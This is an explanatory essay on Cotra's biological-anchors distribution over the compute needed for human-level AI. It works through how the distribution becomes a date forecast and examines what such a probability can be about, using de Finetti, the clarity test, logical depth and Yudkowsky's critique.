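# What a probability distribution over the compute needed for human-level AI means

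## The distribution and how it becomes a forecast

Some forecasters predict when artificial intelligence will match human abilities by estimating how much computation (compute) it would take to train such a system and how much will be available each year. They then look for the first year in which enough is available. The compute needed is much harder to estimate than the compute available. Reasonable-looking starting points for estimating the compute needed differ by a factor of 10^17, so forecasters spread their credence (their degree of belief) over the whole range. The result is a probability distribution over the compute needed for human-level AI.

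Cotra built the best-known distribution of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. This differs slightly from human-level AI, but forecasters have used the distribution for both.

### Units, and how to read the curve

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total compute is measured in FLOP, and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 9 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days perform about 10^26 FLOP.

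When a company builds a new AI system, most of that work goes into training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. A neural network starts in a random state. It then guesses at an example and adjusts its internal wiring according to the right answer, millions of times. The compute needed grows with the size of the network and with the amount of compute each try uses. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system, excluding the FLOP used when people run the finished system.

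Because the amounts of compute vary so much, forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP and was the most compute-intensive training run of 2019 by Cotra's reckoning. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to a 2022 summary of Cotra's work by the research group Epoch AI. On this scale, the step from 10^24 to 10^25 is as wide as the step from 10^40 to 10^41, although the second adds vastly more computation.

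The requirement is the amount of training compute needed to produce the system. Cotra defines it roughly as the amount researchers would need if they had only the algorithms of 2020. A cumulative distribution over the requirement is a rising curve. The horizontal axis shows amounts of compute, and the curve's height at any amount is the probability that the requirement is at most that amount. The median is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve reaches 20% at 10^31 FLOP and 35% at 10^33, the forecaster gives a 15% probability to a requirement between the two. A flat stretch means the forecaster thinks the requirement is unlikely to fall there.

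### Six anchors

Cotra starts from the fact that some process has already produced general intelligence in human brains. The computation that process took would be a rough guide to how much engineers might need, but it could be counted in different ways. One could count what a child's brain does while growing up, or what evolution did to produce brains. One could also take only the size of the brain from biology and estimate the rest from experience with neural networks. Cotra uses six such starting points, or anchors, each with its own probability distribution. The medians below assume 2020 algorithms.

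| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 before adjustment, about 10^28 after | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that learns from tries lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
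| Neural network, medium horizon | The brain-sized network, with tries lasting from minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The brain-sized network, with tries lasting from weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

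The lifetime and evolution figures come from multiplication. For the lifetime figure, Cotra assumes the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s over 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP. For the evolution figure, she assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any moment in the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, and that each had the nervous system of a small worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s. This gives 10^41 FLOP.

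Cotra raises the median of the lifetime estimate from 10^24 by three orders of magnitude, because machines seem to learn far less efficiently than children. By her count, the language model GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She calls the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary, and she also gives the distribution a long tail of larger values. She considers similar arguments for lowering the evolution estimate, since natural selection did not optimise for using little computation, but leaves it unchanged.

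For the three neural-network anchors Cotra uses a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. Cotra centres F on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable numbers, and is centred on about 3 × 10^14. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size. K and α are constants fitted to results from existing networks. α is around 0.8, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many data points.

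The remaining term is H, the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon might be a second for predicting the next word and a year for learning to run a research project. Cotra calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute. With a short horizon of about 32 seconds, a median of 10^31 FLOP corresponds to roughly 3 × 10^13 data points. With the same number of data points and a horizon of a year, the compute requirement is a million times larger, and Cotra's long-horizon median is higher still.

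The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters (about 7.5 × 10^8) and a horizon of one to 32 years. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a small network. She finds the anchor more plausible as a hint about how much of the training would need long horizons.

### From six distributions to one

Before combining the six distributions, Cotra reduces the probability at their low ends. She reasons that if 10^24 FLOP had been enough with 2020 algorithms, some company would already have spent the money and become very rich. She sets the probability below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, makes smaller and smaller reductions between 10^23 and 10^27, and rescales what remains. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which moves its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. It also removes about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and barely changes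 the other anchors.

Cotra sets the weights in the table by judgement, working partly from the top down. She thinks there is about a 90% chance that an evolution-sized amount of computation or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be. The 10% difference goes to the evolution anchor. She divides the 80% into 35 percentage points for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors combined, 30 for the medium horizon, and the remaining 15 for the long horizon.

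Some secondary sources swap two of these weights. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, and a textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA repeats those figures. The final section of Part 3 of Cotra's document gives 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long one. This error is small compared with the disagreement Cotra allows for. She writes that the weights depend on intuitive priors that may differ from person to person, and that she can see how somebody would put the 80% closer to one third. Someone who did so would get a very different curve without disputing any measurement.

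The combined distribution is a weighted mixture. Write R for the requirement, w_i for the weight on anchor i, and P_i for the probability under that anchor's own distribution. Then

P(R ≤ x) = w_1·P_1(R ≤ x) + … + w_6·P_6(R ≤ x)

At x = 3 × 10^34 FLOP, for instance, the medium-horizon anchor is at its median, so it adds half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points, and each other anchor adds its own share. The mixture is very wide because it keeps both the evolution anchor and the lifetime anchor, which are irreconcilable. An average of the six estimates would sit somewhere in the middle and hide that disagreement.

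The curve levels off at 90% because the six weights add up to 90%. The remaining 10% is the probability that the compute requirement is higher than anything the anchors cover, and Cotra does not estimate how much higher. When she turns the distribution into dates, she assumes that in this case transformative AI does not arrive this century.

### From an amount to a year

The step to a date is a comparison. Let R_Y be the requirement with the algorithms of year Y, and C_Y the compute that the biggest training project could buy in that year. Then

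P(enough compute by year Y) = P(R_Y ≤ C_Y)

C_Y is the money available multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. R_Y is the 2020 requirement divided by the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. An equivalent method is to leave the requirement alone and multiply the compute by that factor, which gives "effective compute" in units of 2020 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists the trends that Cotra uses to turn the distribution into a forecast. Algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Under these trends, the probability of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050.

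Much of the uncertainty about the year therefore comes from uncertainty about how much compute is needed. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, each order of magnitude on the horizontal axis would correspond to two years, and two forecasters whose median compute estimates differed by six orders of magnitude would have median dates twelve years apart.

Having enough compute also does not guarantee human-level AI. Karnofsky points out that a training run needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the right task, any of which could cause delay. Human-level AI could also arrive sooner if somebody finds a cheaper method that does not involve one giant training run.

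Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mainly changed the supply side of Cotra's forecast, by adding the effect of AI systems that speed up AI research before they can do everything. The median date was 2043. Davidson describes the distribution as the same as Cotra's, but a note records two changes. Davidson shifts it up by one order of magnitude, because the target is now AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks, and cuts the share for "more than evolution" from 10% to 4%. The resulting median requirement is about 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

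More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dropped the comparison with brains. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its forecasters argue that the performance of actual AI systems is now better evidence. They start from the evaluation group METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. They extend that trend to the level at which they guess an AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, and use this to estimate the effective compute needed. Their forecast therefore still depends on a compute requirement, and they are still uncertain about it.

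A worked case shows the whole step with simple numbers. Take Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP in 2020 terms, and suppose for illustration that the uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve on the scale of orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 4. (Cotra's mixture is lumpier than that.) Now suppose that in some year the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, and that algorithms are 1,000 times better than in 2020. The run is then worth 10^27 × 10^3 = 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is six orders of magnitude below the median:

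(30 − 36) / 4 = −1.5

About 6.7% of a bell curve's area lies more than 1.5 standard deviations below the middle, so the probability that this run is big enough is about 7%.

With ten times as much compute, or algorithms another ten times better, the probability would be about 11%. The choice of median matters more. Davidson also tries a more aggressive distribution with a median of about 10^31. If the standard deviation stays at 4, the original training run then has a probability of 40%.

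Asking whether 7% or 40% is closer to the truth assumes that there is a fact about the compute requirement. Nobody has ever observed such a requirement, and this one is defined only by the algorithms of 2020, which nobody would be training with by the year in question. This leaves open what the 7% is a probability of.

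## What a probability has to be about

People mean different things by "probability", and whether the 7% makes sense depends partly on which meaning a forecaster has in mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five accounts of probability, none of which covers every legitimate use of the word. Three are serious candidates here: how often something happens in a long run of trials, a tendency in the physical world (usually called chance), and a person's degree of belief (credence).

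### Frequency and chance

If a probability is a frequency, it can only describe an event that repeats. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), a guide for climate researchers, uses the example of a morning express train from Kyoto to Tokyo. A record of all its past arrivals shows how often it was on time, and as long as the service does not change, that frequency is its probability of being on time. But if someone says Jones has an 80% chance of winning the next congressional election, the 80% has no meaning on the frequency account, because that election happens only once.

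The first human-level AI will also arrive at most once, and the compute it requires is a quantity, not an event. A forecaster could instead look at similar cases and check how well comparisons with the brain would have predicted the compute needed for champion-level chess, Go and StarCraft. This would produce a frequency, but only for game-playing programs, and a class of translation and image-recognition systems might well produce a different one. The frequency account gives no way to choose the right class. In any case, Cotra did not get her weights by counting cases.

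A single event can have a chance of happening. A radioactive atom has some chance of decaying in the next hour, even if nobody ever observes another atom. But chance doesn't apply to a number that is already fixed. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" describes the person's ignorance rather than the coin.

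The compute requirement, if it exists, is already fixed, like a coin that has landed. Suppose it is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Then the chance that it is at most 10^34 FLOP is 0, the chance that it is at most 10^35 FLOP is 1, and a curve of these chances would be a single vertical step. Cotra's curve rises gradually from about 10^23 FLOP to beyond 10^41 FLOP, so it cannot be a curve of chances.

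Whether a training run succeeds might still depend partly on chance. A neural network starts training in a random state, so two runs of the same size could end differently, and perhaps 30% of runs at a given size would succeed. A graph of that success rate against compute would show chances, but it would differ from Cotra's graph, which is wide because she cannot tell whether a human lifetime or the whole of evolution is the better guide. Repeating a training run with a new random start would not settle that. Chance may also affect the year in which human-level AI arrives, since that depends on funding decisions nobody has made yet. However, the 7% came from a case that took the size of the run and the quality of the algorithms as given, so all of its uncertainty was about the compute requirement.

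The classical account assigns probabilities by dividing the possibilities into equally possible cases. This works badly when the possibilities span many orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster knew only that the compute requirement lies between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP. Treating every amount in the range as equally possible gives a 90% probability that the requirement is above 10^40, because nine tenths of the range lies there. Treating every order of magnitude as equally possible gives about 6%. The classical account has no rule for choosing between the two.

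### Credence

Cotra's curve is much better read as a credence. On the subjective account, a probability is a person's credence in some event X given the information i they have, which the U.S. Climate Change Science Program writes as P(X | i).

*Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* (Cooke, 2014) describes how to measure such beliefs, following the statistician Leonard Savage. A person chooses between two lotteries. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next football World Cup and $100 otherwise, and the other pays the same amounts depending on whether the United States wins. Someone who prefers the French lottery thinks a French win more probable. To get a number, one can replace the American lottery with one that pays out on some of a hundred equally likely tickets. A forecaster who shares Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP would rather bet that the requirement is at most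 10^36 FLOP than hold 49 of those tickets, but would rather hold 51 tickets than make that bet.

Cooke points out that the method breaks down for events that the person can bring about, such as cleaning their own cellar, because a big enough prize would get them to do it. A big prize could not change how much compute the algorithms of 2020 need, but it could encourage somebody to find better algorithms. A lottery on "the compute needed" therefore measures a probability only if its terms specify which algorithms count.

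The lottery also has to pay $10,000 if the requirement is at most 10^36 FLOP and $100 if it is not, so there must be a fact about which is the case.

### De Finetti's random quantity

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective account, wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "probability does not exist". He meant that the world contains no probabilities for people to discover. Berkovitz's study of his philosophy explains that de Finetti rejected every objective interpretation of probability, and the idea that people's credences are guesses at objective probabilities. Cooke makes the same argument against economists who complain that they "don't know the probability distribution" for climate change. In Cooke's words, "there is nothing to not know", because a degree of belief is not a hidden property of the climate.

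If this is right, there is no true distribution over the compute required for Cotra's curve to match, so neither 7% nor 40% is closer to a true probability.

De Finetti held that a credence must be about what he calls a random quantity in *Theory of Probability*, a number that is well determined but unknown to the person who holds the credence. "Random" here means only "unknown", so the number need not come from a random process, and somebody else may already know it. In a passage of the preface that appears in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, his example is the decimal expansion of π, which is completely fixed and which anyone could in principle compute. A person who has not looked up the thousandth decimal can still reasonably give 10% to its being a 7.

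A quantity is "well determined" if its description is precise enough for people to settle a bet on it without arguing about what they were betting on. The thousandth decimal of π meets this condition. So for de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, but the quantity it is about doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

The arithmetic of credences depends on this too. A forecaster who gives 50% to "the requirement is at most 10^36 FLOP" must give 50% to "the requirement is more than 10^36 FLOP". The two have to add up to 100% because exactly one of the claims is true. If the requirement has no value, then perhaps neither is, and a bookmaker who had sold both bets might owe nothing on either. It is then hard to see what would be wrong with giving them 30% each. (Some philosophers of vagueness would resist this step.)

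### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field of decision analysis, turned the same idea into a practical check called the clarity test. A quantity passes if someone who knew every fact, past and future, could state its value without asking what was meant. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), Howard writes that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

Morgan (2006), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, gives the retail price of gasoline in 2008 as an example that fails the test, because the informant would have to ask where, at what time of year and for what octane. Morgan adopts the subjective account of probability but still insists on the test, because a distribution has no meaning without a well-specified quantity. In its *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (2018), the European Food Safety Authority similarly tells assessors to make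 sure that an outcome is well defined before they ask experts for its probability. Its example is the probability that no founding population of a pest enters the European Union within a specified period.

The test concerns the wording of a question, not the amount of evidence. In a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people give red a probability of 50% in both urns, yet prefer to bet on the first. Researchers still argue about whether a single number can describe what people believe about the second urn. But the question of whether a ball drawn from it will be red or blue passes the test, because the informant could answer it. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide, analysts can use subjective probabilities even for questions with little evidence and little expert agreement,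 as long as they specify the question carefully.

The disagreement between Cotra's anchors is therefore not an objection in itself. The seventeen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution figures reflect great ignorance, but people can have credences even when they are very ignorant. Cooke uses the term "shallow uncertainty" for the separate problem of undefined terms and careless wording, and writes, "If you don't know what it means, you can't be uncertain about it."

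### Facts and choices

In *The Nature and Sources of Uncertainty*, a chapter of their textbook *Uncertainty*, Morgan and Henrion (1990) hold that only empirical quantities should have probability distributions, because only they are uncertain and also have a true value. An empirical quantity is a property of the real world that someone could measure, at least in principle, now or later, such as the failure rate of a valve.

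Other numbers have at most a good or appropriate value, rather than a true one. How much a government should spend to prevent one death is a choice, so an official who is unsure about it should run the analysis at $1 million, $10 million and $50 million and see whether the preferred policy changes. Morgan and Henrion would treat the settings that fix a model's scope, such as how many years it covers, the same way. A model's parameters can still be empirical if they stand for something measurable. Climate sensitivity, the warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is a parameter in many models and also a fact about the Earth.

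One person can treat as a fact a number that someone else chooses. Officials choose what value the government puts on preventing a death, and an analyst who wants to predict their choice can give it a probability distribution. Similarly, a forecaster can choose what counts as "human-level", but where a particular panel of judges will draw the line in 2040 is a fact about the panel, so the forecaster can give it a distribution.

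Some researchers disagree with Morgan and Henrion's boundary. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot put probabilities on a decision maker's own values. Cooke allows distributions over a society's preferences as well as over the physical world, and rules them out only for policies that the analyst's side can choose. But Cooke wants modellers to agree first on how they would measure such a preference. The dispute is over which quantities have a true value, and neither Cooke nor Morgan and Henrion would put a distribution on an undefined quantity.

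Their distinction also raises a question about Cotra's weights. The climate guide, which Morgan and Henrion helped to write, describes every model as a simplification. Some models are more useful than others, but none is true. If the anchors are models in this sense, the 30% on the medium horizon cannot be the probability that the medium-horizon model is true. Morgan does praise a method in which experts assign probabilities to the different ways a chemical might cause harm, but each of those is a claim about what happens in the body, which can be true. The most natural alternative reading of the 30% is that Cotra thinks there is about a 30% chance that the compute requirement is close to that model's estimate. On this reading, the weights are meaningful only if the requirement itself is.

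### Three quantities

Before 2012 physicists had not measured the mass of the Higgs boson. An informant who knew every fact could have told them it was about 125 gigaelectronvolts (a unit physicists use for particle masses) without asking them to clarify the question. The physicists' credences concerned that true value, and they could be badly off. Morgan illustrates this with the speed of light. Published estimates since the nineteenth century often had margins of error that were too narrow, which we can see now because there is a true value to compare them with.

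The best length for a novel fails the test. The informant might know the length and sales of every novel that anyone will ever write, and what each reader thought of it, but would still have to ask who the length should be best for and in what way. A publisher could instead ask a question that passes, such as what the median length of the next ten Booker Prize winners will be. But a novelist could know the answer and still think, without being mistaken, that shorter books are better.

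Asked for the compute needed for human-level AI, the informant would have several questions:

- Which algorithms may the researchers use? They could be those of 2020, those of the year in which the training happens, or the best that anyone could ever find.
- Who is trying, and for how long? A single company in a hurry might need far more compute than a whole field with twenty years to look for economical methods.
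- What counts as success? A system might prove theorems better than any mathematician and still be worse than an ordinary manager at running an office.
- Which compute counts? It could be the final training run alone, or also the experiments and failed runs that led up to it.

The anchors differ in what computation they include, since the lifetime figure leaves out the evolution that designed the brain, which the evolution figure includes. Cotra's definition does at least specify which algorithms to assume. Someone who sees only a curve labelled "compute needed for human-level AI" can't tell which computation is counted or which algorithms are assumed.

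This case seems to lie between the other two. Doing a training run and counting the FLOP is an ordinary measurement, which makes the requirement look like an empirical quantity. But somebody has to make several choices before measuring, and at least one of them, what to count as human-level, seems rather like deciding what makes a novel good.

### The argument against the bare distribution

All this adds up to a short argument:

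1. A credence needs a determinate object, meaning a claim that is true or false or a quantity that has a value.
2. "The compute needed for human-level AI" names no such quantity until somebody answers the informant's questions.
3. So a probability distribution over "the compute needed for human-level AI", with no further definition, is about nothing.

If the argument works, neither 7% nor 40% is closer to the truth, just as neither 300 nor 400 pages is closer to the best length for a novel. The argument applies only to the bare distribution, so a forecaster can avoid it by answering the questions, provided the answers determine one number.

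An obvious reply is that people hold sensible credences about loosely worded claims every day. If a credence needed an object as exact as the thousandth decimal of π, hardly anybody would have any credences. "She will very likely be late for dinner" is a good forecast, although nobody has said how many minutes count as late, and a cook who believes it can sensibly put the food in the oven later. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide defends giving the public probabilities on similar grounds, arguing that people cope well enough with rain forecasts and betting odds, even if they get details wrong.

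This seems right, so the demand for a determinate object is too strict as it stands. But the dinner forecast works because the cook and the guest have roughly the same idea of what "late" means, and whether the limit is ten minutes or fifteen hardly changes how likely the guest is to miss it. A number is not much help when people understand the event differently. It fixes a different problem, the vagueness of words like "likely". When Morgan asked members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board what probability they meant by calling a chemical "likely" to cause cancer, the lowest figures they would accept spanned four orders of magnitude. The guide cites advice from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues that people are probably often more confused about which event a forecast concerns than about the numbers.

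With compute, the differences can be large. The 7% in the worked case depended on algorithms 1,000 times better than those of 2020. With the algorithms of 2020 themselves, the same 10^27 FLOP would be nine orders of magnitude below the median:

(27 − 36) / 4 = −2.25

This gives a probability of about 1.2%. Both figures come from the same curve, and both are answers to the question "How likely is it that 10^27 FLOP is enough for human-level AI?" A question worded this loosely is still meaningful, but it refers to several quantities at once, so a forecaster who answers it with a single number has to say which quantity the number is for.

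## Four quantities that "compute needed" can name

Since the compute needed depends on which algorithms the researchers may use, the requirement for human-level AI is a function of knowledge. Write K for a set of algorithms, and R(K) for the smallest amount of training compute with which someone using only the algorithms in K could produce a human-level system. Suppose for now that everybody agrees on what counts as human-level. "Compute needed" can still name at least four quantities:

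- The **absolute minimum** is the least compute with any possible algorithm, whether or not anybody ever finds it.
- A **fixed-date requirement** is the least compute with the algorithms of a particular year. Cotra's distribution is over the 2020 requirement.
- The **arrival requirement** is the least compute with the algorithms that people know when human-level AI first arrives.
- The **compute used** is the amount that the builders of the first human-level system spend on training it.

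Adding algorithms to K can lower R(K) but can't raise it, because nobody has to use the new ones. So as long as people don't forget what they knew in 2020, the arrival requirement is at most the 2020 requirement, and the absolute minimum is at most either of them. The compute used is at least the arrival requirement.

Suppose the 2020 requirement is 10^32 FLOP, and algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient before human-level AI arrives. The arrival requirement is then 10^28 FLOP. The first company to build human-level AI doesn't know the requirement, and trains its system with 5 × 10^28 FLOP. All three numbers are reasonable answers to "How much compute did human-level AI need?"

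| Quantity | Does it have a definite value? | Can anyone observe it? | Use in forecasting a date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute minimum | Yes, but a trivially small one | Roughly, by copying a finished system | None |
| Fixed-date requirement | Only if the hypothetical behind it is precise enough | Indirectly, by running old algorithms on later hardware | Gives the level from which a trend starts |
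| Arrival requirement | Yes, if human-level AI arrives | Only within bounds, since every successful run shows that its own amount was enough | Little, because it presupposes the date |
| Compute used | Yes, once the accounting rules are clear | Yes, from the builders' records | Lets people check a forecast afterwards |

A date forecast needs a fixed-date requirement for every year, not just for 2020. The arrival requirement is one value in that series, but we can't identify it without knowing the arrival date. The compute used is the easiest quantity to observe, but it also depends the most on chance. A rich company might use far more compute than necessary, so forecasting this quantity requires forecasting budgets as well as algorithms.

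### Why the absolute minimum is trivial

The absolute minimum is close to zero, though it might seem the most objective of the four quantities because it doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

A trained neural network is a long list of numbers. Suppose a human-level system has 3 × 10^14 of them, Cotra's central figure. One possible program already contains this list and produces the system by writing it out, which takes very roughly 10^15 steps, perhaps none of them floating-point operations. Training the same system might have taken 10^31 FLOP or 10^38. The absolute minimum over all possible programs is tiny in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to judge which of Cotra's anchors is right.

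Every string of N bits has a "print program", which contains the bits verbatim and a short instruction to output them (Charles Bennett, *Complexity in the Universe*, 1994).

The absolute minimum counts only the compute a program uses when it runs, not the compute someone used earlier to find the numbers it contains. "Any possible algorithm" therefore includes programs that nobody could write without doing the training first. Someone who copies a model's weights from one disk to another hasn't discovered a way to train it with less compute. But excluding the copy requires specifying which programs people could write without already having the answer, which makes the definition depend on their knowledge again.

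### Logical depth

We can also exclude the print program because it is at least as long as the system it prints. Bennett's logical depth does this by treating the shortest program that outputs a string as the string's most plausible explanation, and that program's running time as the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

The running time of the shortest program would be an unstable measure, because a program a few bits longer might finish far sooner. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, therefore uses two parameters. A string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. A program is compressible by s bits if a program s bits shorter can generate it. Bennett counts each of the extra bits as an ad hoc assumption, so every fast program for a deep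 string involves many such assumptions.

A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because they have no pattern, and a program that just lists them is about as short as any other that produces them. The second million digits of π might be deep, because they look random and the known short program has to calculate the first million digits before it reaches them. But nobody has proved that there is no program that is both short and fast.

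A trained network is plausibly like the digits of π. At 16 bits each, 3 × 10^14 parameters take up about 5 × 10^15 bits. Suppose the training code, the data and the random starting values all fit into 10^14 bits. The print program is then compressible by about 98%, so any reasonable choice of s rules it out. The remaining programs might have to do something like the original training, in which case the depth would be far more than 10^15 steps.

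This repairs the definition but requires some further choices. Depth is a property of a single string, but many different systems would count as human-level, and the shallowest of them might be a program that does all its training when first switched on. (Bennett calls such an object "ambitious" because it sets off a long computation but contains no evidence of having been through one.) So the definition also needs a limit on how slowly the finished system may run. The training data may also be deep, since human writing is a by-product of evolution and Bennett points out that deep objects tend to make their surroundings deep. A forecaster would therefore want the depth of the system relative to its data, meaning the time that near-shortest programs take to compute the system when given the data as input.

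Once these choices are made, the quantity has a definite value, but no general method can calculate it. Calculating it requires finding the near-shortest programs, which means knowing which short programs eventually produce the right output, and no algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever stop. According to Bennett, people can prove that a deep string is deep with exponential effort, but they can't prove that a string is shallow when it is.

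The value also depends on the type of computer. Bennett gives the example of one machine needing t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t steps. Theorists can usually ignore this difference, but it would turn 10^30 steps into about 10^60, a larger gap than the full spread of Cotra's anchors.

The main problem with using logical depth for forecasting is that it doesn't depend on what engineers know, so it would be the same in 1950 and 2050. The near-shortest program could be one that nobody will ever think of, and a company would use a longer program if it ran faster.

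### Yudkowsky's two graphs

A date forecast does need to consider what engineers know, and Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that this makes the date unpredictable. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, wrote the piece as invented conversations with forecasters, including one set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. In Yudkowsky's telling, which some readers of Moravec's book dispute, Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not.

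Moravec's figure was a speed for running a mind, whereas Cotra's is a total for training one. Yudkowsky thinks that the two forecasts fail for the same reason. The timing depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time,
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms over time,
- how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI at each level of knowledge.

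Forecasters have a good graph of available computing power. They also need a graph of knowledge over time (K as a function of the year) and a graph of the hardware needed at each level of knowledge (R as a function of K), but Yudkowsky writes that "neither of these graphs are available".

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke he calls "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum IQ.

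He doesn't think biology can supply the level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can deliver 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people are tempted to compare their computation only because they know less about it.

Yudkowsky calls the hardware needed at each level of knowledge an unknown "background parameter", so he seems to accept that there is a fact about how much is needed. He objects that forecasters have no way to find it out.

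The best reply is that a forecaster doesn't need the two missing graphs separately. Nobody has a unit for "knowledge about AI", but a date forecast needs only the requirement in each year, and knowledge drops out when one graph is fed into the other. Cotra's 2020 requirement gives a level, and a trend in algorithmic efficiency gives a slope. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, then

R_Y = R_2020 / g^(Y − 2020)

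If Davidson's median requirement of 10^36 FLOP halved every two and a half years, it would halve ten times in 25 years. That is a factor of about 1,000, which would bring the median to 10^33 FLOP in 2045.

Yudkowsky anticipates this reply, attributing it to an imaginary spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, and answers by extending the trend into the past. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, he argues, then researchers with only 2017 techniques could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Researchers with only 2006 techniques could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, which beat a top professional in 2016. He finds this not believable, because in 2006 researchers were only just learning to train networks with several layers.

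He didn't test either case, and the imaginary spokesperson denies that the model implies them. But the Go example still looks like a problem for a trend this slow. Some methods stop improving however much compute they get, so a modest multiplier wouldn't help them. The example is a weaker argument against any trend at all, since a much steeper one might fit.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that algorithms have recently improved by a factor of about 3 a year, whereas Cotra assumed 1.3. Over six years, that compounds to a factor of about 730 instead of about 5, so the compute requirement for 2026 would be about 150 times lower than Cotra's trend implied. Alexander also reports that when John Crox put newer growth rates for algorithms and compute into Davidson's model, the predicted year moved from 2043 to 2030.

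So the slope was badly wrong, but Alexander says that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened by early 2026, and that researchers could still describe better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. This supports the reply fairly well, though the measurements come from systems below human level and don't show whether a single multiplier can compare very different algorithms.

### The same four quantities in chess

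Chess shows how the compute needed depends on algorithms, and its goal, beating the world champion, is clear. Everybody agrees that IBM's Deep Blue reached it on 11 May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov in a match under tournament conditions. The compute here is what a program uses to choose its moves, not training compute, but the four quantities differ from one another in the same way.

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the compute used by Deep Blue. Hsu designed the machine's 480 special-purpose chips, which 30 ordinary processors controlled. Together they examined 200 million positions per second, or close to 40 billion for each move. An ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position, so Hsu puts the speed at about 8 × 10^12 operations per second. Even this number depends on some choices, because the chips didn't execute ordinary instructions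 and would have been five times faster at their theoretical peak.

The arrival requirement was probably lower. Hsu writes that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team preferred to spend the time on chess knowledge. Nobody knows how small a machine could have beaten Kasparov with the methods of 1997, because IBM had no reason to try a smaller one.

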